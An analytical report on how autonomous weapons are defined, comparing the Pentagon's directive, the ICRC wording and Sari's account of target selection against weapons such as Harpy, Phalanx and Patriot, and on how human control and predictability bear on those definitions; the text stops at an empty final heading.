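# What Makes a Weapon Autonomous: Machine Decisions, Human Control and Foreseeable Behaviour

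## Background: why the definition matters and the weapons used to test it

An autonomous weapon system is most commonly defined as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (that is, attack) targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense adopted this definition in a 2012 policy directive, and Saxon's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), is built on nearly the same wording. But no treaty defines the term, and other definitions differ widely. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn, or even for beings with free will. Campaigners use a much less demanding definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, requires only that the weapon select and engage targets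 by processing sensor data rather than on human input.

In this report, activation is the moment after which a weapon can apply force without a further human decision. This may be when somebody presses a fire button, or it may be years before the explosion, as when a soldier buries and arms a mine. The operator is the person who activates, directs or supervises the weapon. Several people can share that role, such as a commander who orders an air-defence gun into service and the crew who supervise it.

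### What hangs on the definition

A rule on autonomous weapons applies to whatever weapons its definition covers, so governments have good reason to check a proposed definition against their own arsenals.

Taken literally, the common formula covers old weapons as well as new ones. Saxon conceded that such weapons have arguably been in use for decades, citing Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that first went aboard a ship in 1980, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counted at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems, which is nearly half the world's states. The oldest model they found still in service, the Soviet S-75 Dvina, dates from 1957. A flat ban on everything under the common formula could require many of these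 countries to give up equipment they rely on against incoming missiles, and they seem unlikely to sign it.

Even the number of countries counted depends on which weapons are included. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for a Washington think tank, found only some 30 nations that had or were developing defences able to fire by themselves under human supervision. The gap between that figure and the 89 countries on the map is probably due in part to differences in research effort, but it also arises because the map includes countries with "semi-automatic" systems.

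The category grows further if "select" is read a little more broadly. The Zaunkönig, a German torpedo of the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. If following a sensor counts as selecting a target, autonomous weapons are some eighty years old and, as Scharre and Horowitz remark, people are making a fuss about nothing. They started instead from the premise that autonomous weapons, whatever they turn out to be, "generally do not exist today", and concluded that a definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong.

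That was a sensible place to start in 2015, but nobody can now simply assume that autonomous weapons do not exist. Even then the two had to list exceptions, including the Israeli Harpy. In November 2026 Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International called autonomous weapons "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and pointed to growing reports of testing and deployment. Horn is a campaigner, however, and the news outlet Anews cautioned the same month that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in particular attacks.

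A second difficulty with working backwards is that it treats old weapons as harmless. Scharre and Horowitz argued that rules are flawed if they cover systems that militaries have used widely for decades "without significant concerns". The record of Patriot, an American air-defence system, does not fit that description well. The Army no longer uses its automatic mode because of past friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress.

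Narrow definitions have the opposite problem of covering too few weapons. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it learns or understands what it is doing, a ban on autonomous weapons may cover nothing that any army owns, and a government could sign it without giving anything up.

Much less depends on the definition if the rule has tiers. Human Rights Watch and its partners can use a wide definition because they want a treaty that prohibits certain autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Phalanx could fall under that definition and stay in service, subject to conditions. But the treaty would still have to separate the weapons it prohibits from those it regulates, and that requires another concept, such as adequate human control or predictable behaviour, that is no easier to define than autonomy.

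### The convention, the experts and the law

States debate this mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The detailed rules are in attached protocols. According to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), there are five, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and none deals with autonomous weapons. The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013. After three years of informal meetings, they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems to continue the work formally.

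The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch blames the years of stalemate largely on states that have done so. The rule probably also shapes the wording of the texts that pass. States that build these weapons and states that want to ban them must both accept the wording, which favours phrases that each side can interpret in its own way.

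On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted its final report by consensus, including agreed wording on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The report left open whether any future instrument would be legally binding. That question went to the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, held from 16 November to the early hours of the 21st. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were against. The compromise, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), was two more years of work, in which the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, but the CCW decides by consensus, so that majority could not settle the matter.

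International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons in any case. Three of its duties will matter later:

- Distinction: those who attack must tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the latter.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
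- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to check the target and to spare civilians.

These duties fall on people. Proportionality in particular depends on what a person expects from an attack, so what an operator can anticipate matters legally however the weapon is classified.

### Seven weapons

Definitions are easier to judge against particular weapons than in the abstract, and manufacturers' labels are a poor guide to what a weapon does. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Harpy, told Saxon by e-mail in June 2015 that "there is always a man-in-the-loop" when its weapon acquires a target, meaning that a human is part of the process. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes the same weapon as "fully autonomous". Newer versions have a mode that lets an operator call off the attack, but this does not reconcile the two statements. The descriptions below therefore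 cover only what triggers each weapon and what a human does.

An anti-vehicle mine is a simple device. A soldier lays it, arms it and leaves, and the weight of a passing vehicle or, in some models, its magnetic field sets off the charge. Nobody makes a decision at that moment, although Scharre and Horowitz point out that the people who placed the mine often know exactly where it is.

An unguided artillery rocket has no sensor for finding targets. The crew aims the launcher at a set of coordinates and fires, and the rocket flies until its fuze detonates the warhead. The crew cannot steer the rocket or call it back after launch, which has been true of most projectiles since the sling and stone.

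The pilot of a remotely piloted drone sits at a control station and watches video from the aircraft. The pilot selects each target, marks it, for instance with a laser, and releases the missile or bomb. Nothing the drone's sensors detect will start an attack unless the pilot acts on it.

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past all other defences. Its radar tracks an object, and its computer checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed lies between set limits. If all three are true, the gun fires at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, and the system then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that in air defences of this kind, a commander decides when to activate the system, keeps watch and can stop it. On Phalanx, the crew can also adjust the speed limits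 by hand.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and several launchers. CSIS's *Patriot*, a think-tank profile, lists aircraft, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles among its targets. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies what the radar tracks, sends an electronic query to identify friendly aircraft, and recommends targets; a human operator then decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, which the US Army no longer uses, the system performs the same steps but launches without waiting for the operator's decision.

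Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. The crew programs the area and launches the aircraft, and IAI advertises that they can do this without knowing the target's location beforehand. A seeker picks up radar emissions, and the aircraft dives onto a radar that meets its stored criteria. A newer version can stay in the air for nine hours. On Saxon's reading, the last human decision is the decision to launch.

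The seventh weapon is a general type of small attack drone that a pilot steers by radio using live video from its camera. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and onboard software then keeps the drone pointed at it. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone carries on and hits what the pilot marked, and nobody can call it off. Most homing missiles work in much the same way, in that a human assigns the target in advance and the missile only has to track and reach it.

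### Three questions to keep apart

The first question is what the weapon senses, picks out and attacks after activation. The second is what role the human has. Somebody may have to approve each attack, may watch with the power to stop it, or may have no part in it. The third is how well the operator could have predicted, at activation, what the weapon would hit, when and where.

Writers can easily shift from one to another without noticing. In its explainer on the November conference, Anews first described weapons that can start attacks based on sensor data and predefined target characteristics. It then wrote that "this means" the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. The first statement is about the machine and the second is about a person's knowledge, and only the words "this means" connect them.

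The inference may hold, but the International Committee of the Red Cross seems to treat autonomy and unpredictability as separable. In demands that Anews reported after the conference, it urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and only to restrict the others. Singling out unpredictable weapons makes sense only if a weapon can select and engage targets by itself and still behave in a way its operator can foresee.

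## Autonomy as sensing, deciding and acting

Engineers use "autonomy" in a modest sense, which Boulanin and Verbruggen define as the ability of a machine to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with its surroundings. On their account, any physical machine with this ability senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts. "Decide" is a technical term here and does not imply understanding. A mine, for example, decides to explode only in the sense that its fuze responds to some loads and not to others.

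### The cycle in Harpy

Harpy, the loitering munition that attacks radars, shows how the steps fit together once the crew have programmed and launched it.

Sensing requires both a sensor and software, because a sensor alone produces only raw data. Software compares the signal from Harpy's seeker with a target profile, a stored description of what the weapon is to attack. For a target radar, the profile might be a frequency and a pattern of pulses.

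Much target-recognition software matches patterns in this way, and it can make mistakes that no human would. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a lion too slightly for the human eye to notice, and the software labelled it a library. A radar signal is simpler than a photograph, so Harpy may be less prone to such errors. But in either case the software has only matched an input to a stored pattern. Whether the matching object is an enemy radar depends on how well the crew chose the profile and the area.

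The control system then uses the result to choose what to do. If the signal matches, Harpy dives; otherwise it keeps circling. To act, the machine needs actuators, such as the motors that move its control surfaces, and end-effectors, the parts that exert force on the world. Harpy's end-effectors are its wings and its warhead.

The aircraft must sense, decide and act repeatedly because its position relative to the radar changes as it dives. The seeker keeps supplying fresh data, and the control system keeps correcting the course, until the warhead explodes. The crew wrote the rule applied in each cycle, but they did not choose which radar would satisfy it or when.

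The three steps can be spread across several machines. Harpy carries its seeker, computer and warhead in a single airframe, whereas a Patriot battery senses with its radar, decides in its control station and acts through separate launchers. A Patriot launcher examined alone would seem to have no autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz therefore count the munition, sensor, launching platform, targeting process and communications links as parts of the "weapon system".

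### Reactive and deliberative control

Machines differ most in how they decide. Boulanin and Verbruggen distinguish between reactive and deliberative control, a division they take from a standard textbook on artificial intelligence.

A reactive system goes straight from a situation to an action. The simplest type follows a list of if-then rules. For example, a landmine may detonate if the weight on it is between X and Y kilogrammes. Such rules work only where the sensors can detect everything that matters. A pressure fuze measures only weight, so it can't distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's lorry of the same weight.

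Some reactive systems also contain a model of the world, a mathematical representation of how the surroundings change and how the machine's actions affect them. A robot vacuum cleaner's model may be just a map of the floor. The map lets the machine keep track of corners its sensors cannot currently detect, but the machine still follows fixed rules.

In deliberative control, the programmer supplies a goal instead of a fixed response to each situation. The software combines a model of the world with a value function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a robot that has to pick up an object, Boulanin and Verbruggen suggest 1 for success, 0 for failure and perhaps 0.5 if the robot lifts the object and then drops it. The software estimates where each available action would lead and picks the one with the best value. Some value functions measure only whether the machine reaches the goal,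 while others also account for time or fuel. The homing function of Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, uses the second kind to find the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a target, and then tracks the target until it can attack.

The sophistication of a control system is a poor guide to how much depends on its output. Meteor uses all its calculation to reach a target that was fixed in advance, while the mine's one crude rule determines which vehicle blows up. These examples suggest that deliberative control is not necessarily the more autonomous kind, or the kind that should worry regulators more.

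One weapon can also contain both kinds, so a single label for the whole weapon would hide the differences between its functions. Harpy could decide to attack using a single if-then rule, but it probably needs a model and much more computation to fly the search pattern and steer the dive.

Deliberative systems can handle situations their designers did not foresee, which is an advantage in war. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that this does not make them unpredictable or give them free will, since they still do only what their programming prescribes. The later discussion of predictability covers how far complex programming can still surprise its users.

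### Functions and platforms

Boulanin and Verbruggen deliberately called their subject "autonomy in weapon systems" rather than "autonomous weapon systems". They consider the notion of autonomy as a general attribute of a system imprecise, "if not meaningless", because what matters is the task that the machine carries out by itself. Scharre and Horowitz agree. A so-called autonomous car may drive from one place to another without help, but a person still chooses the destination and perhaps the route, so the car is autonomous only for some functions.

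The remotely piloted drone is the clearest military case. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, listed automatic take-off and landing, flight between waypoints and automatic return to base after a lost link as proven techniques. A drone with these could fly a whole mission by itself, but the pilot would still select every target and release every missile.

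A warship with Phalanx is the reverse case, because a full crew steers the ship but the gun fires without an order from any of them. The presence or absence of people on board therefore does not show whether a machine chooses what to shoot at, although popular discussion of "drones" often confuses the two.

Even an attack on a single target consists of many functions. Scharre and Horowitz list acquiring, tracking, identifying and cueing potential targets, aiming, selecting specific targets, prioritising them, timing the shot, homing, and detonating. Militaries automated some of these long ago. The crew of an unguided artillery rocket handles almost all of these functions, but if the rocket has an impact fuze, the fuze automatically senses the impact and sets off the warhead.

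A drawback of the functional approach is that somebody has to decide where one function ends and another begins. Engineering facts do not determine whether "identifying" a radar and "selecting" it are two tasks or one. In Harpy, a single comparison with the target profile appears to do both.

### What "more autonomous" can mean

Scharre and Horowitz argue that people use "autonomy" for three different things and often mix them up. One is the command relationship between human and machine, which runs from a machine that stops and waits for human input to a machine that no human can interrupt. Another is the machine's complexity. The third is the type of decision people have handed over to it. They compare a mine with a toaster. Both use simple mechanical switches and run without further human involvement once set, so they match in complexity and command relationship. They differ in the decision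 handed over, which is when to explode for the mine and when to stop heating the bread for the toaster.

The small attack drone, which a pilot steers by video until onboard software takes over the final approach, could become "more autonomous" in each of these ways:

- The enemy jams the radio link after the pilot has marked a target. The pilot can no longer call the drone off, so the command relationship has changed, although the drone and its software are exactly what they were a second earlier.
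- The manufacturer installs better tracking software, which keeps hold of a moving vehicle through smoke. The machine is more complex, but it still pursues whatever the pilot marked.
- The manufacturer lets the software pick the target, perhaps by a rule as crude as "the warmest object in view". The new software might well be simpler than the old. What has changed is the type of decision.

Only the third change lets the machine choose what to attack. The first matters because it removes a chance to correct a mistake. Yet the same words could truthfully advertise the second and third changes in a sales brochure, and a critic could make the same objection to all of them.

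Scharre and Horowitz call the three dimensions independent, in the sense that a weapon's position on one does not fix its position on the others. But the command relationship can be described only once the decision in question is specified. The pilot of the small drone has complete command over the choice of target but, once the link has failed, none over the approach. It would be more accurate to settle the type of decision first, then use the other two dimensions to describe how the machine carries it out and what a human can do about it.

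### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Many writers distinguish autonomous machines from simpler ones by their complexity. Scharre and Horowitz describe three terms used this way. "Automatic" devices, such as toasters, trip wires and mines, give simple mechanical responses. "Automated" systems, such as self-driving cars, follow more complex rules. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody can predict directly by reading their code, such as a robot that taught itself to walk.

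On this usage, an old mechanical thermostat is automatic, a programmable one is automated, and the Nest thermostat, which learns from experience, is autonomous. Phalanx checks course, path and speed and shoots down aircraft by itself, but it would presumably count as automated rather than autonomous.

A law on weapons could hardly use the ladder in that form, but there might still be a difference in kind somewhere on it. One candidate is the ability to cope with variation. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that engineers usually keep the label "automatic" for machines that cannot accommodate uncertainty in their surroundings. But this ability is a matter of degree. Even a mechanical thermostat copes with uncertainty about one variable, the temperature, while a self-driving car copes with thousands of variables. Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist whom they quote, likewise proposed measuring a robot's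 autonomy by how far one can vary its environment before the robot fails.

Another proposed difference between automated and autonomous systems is a grasp of purpose. Andrew Williams, whom they also quote, defines an automated system as one that follows a predefined set of rules, and an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action. Following rules does not make automated systems different in kind, because deliberative systems also follow rules for searching through actions and evaluating them. Meteor receives a goal and works out the route, so on a generous reading it already acts on higher-level intent. If "understand" is read strictly, it is hard to say what would qualify. Williams also includes predictability in his definitions. Anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output, whereas an autonomous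 aircraft's individual actions may not be predictable. Adopting his definitions therefore means assuming, before examining any weapon, that autonomy and unpredictability go together.

Learning is the strongest candidate for what sets an autonomous weapon apart from a simpler one such as a mine. No programmer writes the rule that a learning machine ends up with, but this real difference in the rule's origin does not necessarily change what the machine does afterwards. If the engineers switch off learning before the weapon goes into service, the finished software turns sensor readings into actions by a fixed procedure, as the mine's fuze does, though the software's procedure is far more complicated.

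The history of the word "autonomy" does not support the ladder either. According to the Defense Science Board, engineers first applied it to the fly-ball governor, a purely mechanical device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The governor is a very clear example of an "automatic" machine. The Board's definition covers any capability that makes an action automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing, so it includes both the bottom and top rungs of the ladder.

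The words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" may be convenient shorthand for simple, complicated and very complicated. Scharre and Horowitz concede that there are no clear boundaries between them, and Boulanin and Verbruggen add that it is difficult in practice to measure which category a system belongs to. A rule that applied only to "autonomous" weapons in this sense would give manufacturers a reason to describe their products as automated.

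### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The first two are roughly the "sense" step of the cycle, the third corresponds to "decide", and the fourth to "act". A designer can automate each stage to a different extent.

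For the extent they used a scale of ten levels, which goes back to work by Sheridan in the 1970s. It fits the choice of action best:

1. The human makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
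7. The computer acts and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the human learns of it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

The table below applies the scheme to Phalanx and the remotely piloted drone. The wording of the levels suits decisions better than sensing or shooting, so the other stages have only a rough grade. All the entries are judgements, and someone with the same facts could reasonably change one or two.

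| Stage | Phalanx | Remotely piloted drone |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: the radar tracks objects without help | Low to medium: the camera supplies video, and the crew choose where to point it |
| Analysing information | High: the computer checks course, predicted path and speed | Low: the pilot interprets the video |
| Choosing an action | Level 6 or 7: the gun fires if all conditions hold, unless the crew stop it | Level 1: the pilot selects the target |
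| Carrying out the action | High: the gun fires and the system assesses the result | Medium: the pilot releases the weapon, and a guided missile then steers itself |

The drone is rated level 1 on the assumption that no software suggests targets to the pilot. If software did, the rating would rise to 3 or 4, although someone watching the aircraft would see no difference.

Phalanx's score is uncertain because level 6 requires that the human have time for a veto, and the crew's time depends on how soon the radar detects the missile and how fast it is coming. The same gun in the same mode could be at level 6 in one engagement and level 7 in the next, so the level is not purely a property of the machine.

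Patriot shows why it helps to rate each stage separately. Its two modes differ mainly at one stage, where the semi-automatic mode, in which a human approves each launch, is level 5 and the automatic mode is level 6 or 7. A single number for the whole weapon, such as an average, would barely reflect this difference, even though the US Army now uses only the semi-automatic mode.

Separating the stages also shows who interpreted the sensor data, which the phrase "a human decides" leaves out. The drone pilot and the operator of a semi-automatic Patriot both decide whether to fire, but the pilot has interpreted the video personally, while the Patriot operator judges a picture in which the computer has already labelled the tracks. If a label is wrong, the operator may in good faith approve an attack on the wrong aircraft.

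A score describes how designers have divided up the work, but it is a much weaker guide to how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to their fellow researcher Kaber, accept his point that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They also agree that the interaction between people and automation probably depends on more than how humans process information. A level 6 system, for example, guarantees the operator a chance to veto, but the score doesn't predict whether the operator will use it.

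### Why the Defense Science Board gave up on levels

Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. In 2012 the Defense Science Board reviewed many of the Pentagon's studies of "levels of autonomy", concluded that they were "counter-productive", and recommended that the department abandon the idea.

The Board objected partly because the studies had misread Sheridan. He had wanted his levels to describe how a human and a machine were interacting at a given moment in a mission. Planners treated them as stages of development, giving each vehicle a single level and counting a move to the next as progress. The Board replied that a mission involves many functions that run at the same time and change as it proceeds, each with its own division of labour, so a system can be at several levels at once. For example, a drone that holds its course by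 itself while its pilot examines a building is at the top of the scale for flying and at the bottom for targeting.

The Board also worried that designers who aim for a level of autonomy concentrate on the computer and neglect the people who have to work with it. In its account, this produced brittle systems that performed well in expected situations but needed extra staff to cope with others. It linked new ways of failing in more autonomous platforms to deaths from friendly fire, citing research on Patriot.

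The Board proposed that, instead of using levels, designers examine a system from three sides: which people in the chain of command each function serves, how the split between human and computer shifts over the phases of a mission, and what trade-offs the design makes. For example, software optimised for familiar conditions may perform worse in unfamiliar ones. Some of this influenced later work, including *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for the defence industry by the head of a Pentagon research group, which began from the Board's definition and framework.

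The Board had a stake in this debate, because the Pentagon had asked it to find ways to use autonomy "more aggressively". It also complained that talk of levels of autonomy fed fears of machines out of control. Its reassurance that humans supervise all autonomous systems "at some level" should be read with that stake in mind. Nobody supervises an anti-vehicle mine after the soldiers leave, unless supervision includes designing and laying it, and that definition would cover every weapon.

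The criticism of levels does not depend on the reassurance, however, and it applies to lawmakers as much as to designers. No one could apply a treaty that banned weapons "above level 6" unless it specified a function and a moment, and Phalanx might cross the line when a faster missile appeared. Four months after the Board reported, the Pentagon adopted the definition that most writers now use, which names a task rather than a level.

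### A necessary condition

All seven test weapons contain a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, if only in a rocket's impact fuze. The cycle alone therefore cannot make a weapon autonomous in any sense worth regulating, though no weapon can be autonomous without it. An unguided rocket flies to the coordinates its crew chose, whether a tank, a school or nothing is there, because no sensor reading of what is there affects its path. A machine has a share in choosing a target only if its sensors register something about the possible targets and that information affects whether, when or where the weapon strikes.

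The mine, Harpy, Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode pass this test. The small attack drone passes only in part, because the video image changes where it flies but not which vehicle it pursues.

There is no engineering reason to treat choosing a target as more important than timing a fuze or routing a missile. A designer can automate all three, and some of the less important functions are harder to program. The ranking has to come from law and ethics, which are concerned with who or what gets hit. Most official definitions focus on selecting and engaging a target, so they depend heavily on what "select" means, as the earlier example of the Zaunkönig torpedo suggested.

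## Selecting and engaging a target

The Pentagon's functional definition classifies a weapon by the tasks it performs without a human, regardless of the machinery that performs them. These tasks are the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, a term the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) introduced to separate them from navigation, communications and everything else a modern weapon does automatically. The United States defended this approach in a submission to the UN. In its view, the most important issue is that users can rely on these weapons to select and engage targets. It warned that a definition based on "levels" of autonomy or on technical criteria might become obsolete as the field advances.

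Gubrud (2015) criticised much else in the American policy but found its definition helpful because it avoids arguments about free will and moral autonomy. A machine that follows its programming exactly can still be autonomous under this definition.

There is agreement that "engage" means to attack, but not on what "select" means. Sari (2026), a professor of international law, found in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no participant in the Geneva talks had proposed another meaning for "engage".

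### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon revised its 2012 directive in January 2023. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines three kinds of weapon system:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements", even if the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
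- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Autonomous weapon systems include supervised ones, so Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, is autonomous even though its crew can stop it.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to select its targets. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". It defines a specific target group as a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not qualify, so an operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

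A weapon is still semi-autonomous if the operator selects the targets and the machine does almost everything else. The machine may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) compares semi-autonomous weapons to today's precision-guided weapons.

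The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" do, so a single weapon could meet both definitions. For example, a missile that locks on after launch uses its seeker to find a target only once it is in flight, and it can home in on any suitable object it encounters. The directive still classifies it as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the targets they selected are within the seeker's reach when it switches on.

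The missile's category depends on how the crew uses it, so an engineer could not determine it by taking the missile apart. Sari points out that if the crew lets the seeker acquire any member of a class of targets within a search area, the weapon comes closer to selecting its own target. *The Autonomy Aspect of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2025 American working paper that Sari quotes, explains that operators generally fire these missiles when they anticipate that the weapon will lock on to the intended target. The classification therefore already depends partly on what the operator can anticipate, although the definition of an autonomous weapon mentions only tasks.

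It is unclear whether the 2023 text is still in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an update, a period that ended in early September. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as still to come, and Sari was still citing the 2023 version in August. A newer text may have changed the definitions since then.

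### The Red Cross definition

In a 2026 paper that Sari quotes, the ICRC describes autonomous weapon systems as those that select and engage "one or more targets without human intervention". This is close to the American wording.

The directive includes the words "once activated" and "further", which have no equivalent in the ICRC's formula. Read literally, the ICRC's formula would cover no weapon, because people build, program and launch all of them. The ICRC plainly means intervention after activation, so the difference is probably only in drafting.

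The word "can" may matter more, because the directive covers what a weapon is able to do, whereas the ICRC's wording covers what it does. Under the directive, a Patriot battery seems to count as an autonomous weapon system as long as it has an automatic mode, even if the army never uses that mode. Under the ICRC's wording, it arguably counts only while that mode is running.

The ICRC also refers to a "human" where the directive refers to an "operator". The directive's 2012 version used "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so software cannot fill the role. The ICRC's term is still wider, because a commander at a distant headquarters who approves an attack is a human who intervenes, whether or not that commander "operates" the weapon.

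Only the American text mentions supervision, but a supervised weapon can count as autonomous under both texts, because no human has intervened if the crew of Phalanx watch it fire and do nothing.

The two bodies differ most in what they have meant by "select". In 2015 the ICRC explained the word as to "search for or detect, identify, track" a target, but under the directive a machine can acquire, identify and track potential targets and still be semi-autonomous.

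### Selection as a process

In everyday English, "select" means to choose between alternatives. Sari argues that armed forces do not make this choice in a single act, using NATO's targeting procedure as the model.

Suppose NATO is planning attacks on an enemy's air defences. The North Atlantic Council, its political body, approves the sets of targets that planners may consider. Analysts then locate a particular radar, describe what it does and put it on a list of candidates. Other staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and current. Reviewers decide whether the radar is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. Planners rank it against other targets, and the commander approves a final list. Just before the attack, the crew must confirm that the object in front of them is the radar on the list.

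Each stage removes some candidates. When a target appears unexpectedly, NATO applies the same kinds of criteria faster and less formally, sometimes within a single team.

In principle, a machine could take over any of these stages, but Sari considers it unrealistic at present for one deployed weapon to take over all of them. It would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre, live access to a wider network, and the ability to judge how far to trust a source. The usual counterexample is the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition that a UN panel reported was used in Libya in 2020 and credited with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that even if the panel was right, its account does not show that the weapon developed and validated targets on board. But a weapon can meet the functional definition without doing any of that, and a Kargu-2 would meet it if it found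 and attacked a vehicle that no human had picked out.

At the other extreme, humans complete the whole process before launch. For example, when an anti-radar missile is fired at a particular radar, its seeker may improve accuracy but does not select the target.

Most of the weapons that worry lawyers lie between these extremes. Humans choose a class of targets, write the criteria for belonging to it and decide how close a match must be. The machine then searches an area, selects an individual object that meets the criteria and can attack it without further human approval.

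If "select" in the definition refers to the whole process, no existing weapon qualifies, because none selects targets without human intervention. Some weapons do qualify if it refers only to the final narrowing of possible targets, but the definition then leaves out everything people did before that. Sari accepts the wide meaning and asks which parts of selection people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine. This approach also leads to a dispute with the ICRC about when an attacker can fulfil the legal duty to verify a target.

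The directive avoids the problem by defining target selection more narrowly. Choosing a class of target does not count, so when a crew sends out a weapon to hunt for a class, the weapon does all the selecting. Most weapons would fall into the same category under Sari's account and the directive. The directive's test is easier to apply because it only requires checking whether an operator had picked out the particular object or the particular group it belongs to. Sari's account is better for comparing weapons that fail that test, since one may leave far more to the machine than another.

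### Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari compares Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. The bomb has an electro-optical sensor, which works with images, and software that learns before the strike what a type of target looks like.

In standard use of the SPICE-250, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns a particular target to each bomb before release. The bomb does not select targets itself, so it would be semi-autonomous under the directive. Rafael said in 2019 that users must decide in their own rules whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target. The company also said that automatic selection of a secondary target might be added later.

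Sari therefore imagines a system like the SPICE-250 searching an area for several classes of target whose positions are unknown at launch. The table compares this scenario with Harpy.

| Task | Harpy | SPICE-250 in Sari's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what may be attacked | Humans choose hostile air-defence radars | Humans choose several classes, such as mobile air defences and self-propelled guns |
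| Building the target profile | Humans assemble a library of radar signatures | Humans approve profiles based on features the software has learned |
| Setting how certain a match must be | Humans | Humans |
| Searching the area and matching objects | Machine | Machine |
| Ranking several matches | Little or none | Machine, by criteria that humans set |
| Keeping hold of the chosen target | Brief, because Harpy dives once it has a match | Machine tracks the object until impact |

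Both weapons are autonomous in the functional sense, because the machine selects the individual object. The SPICE-250 must do more to identify its target, and its matching is less direct. Harpy detects radar emissions, which are part of what makes something an active radar, whereas the SPICE-250 matches a visual appearance that stands in for the legally relevant property. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of Sari's analysis, notes that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that this does not settle whether a detected object is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

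Sari may slightly understate the difficulty of Harpy's task. A signature identifies a radar's type but not its owner. If a neutral country or a friendly force operates the same model nearby, Harpy could match the signature correctly and still attack the wrong radar.

If the weapon learned during the flight and adjusted its own profiles or its threshold for a match, it would be partly redefining the class of targets as well as finding members of it. Sari says this would blur the line between applying a human's legal judgment and making a new one. Software that engineers train and then freeze before the flight does not raise this problem.

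### The mine

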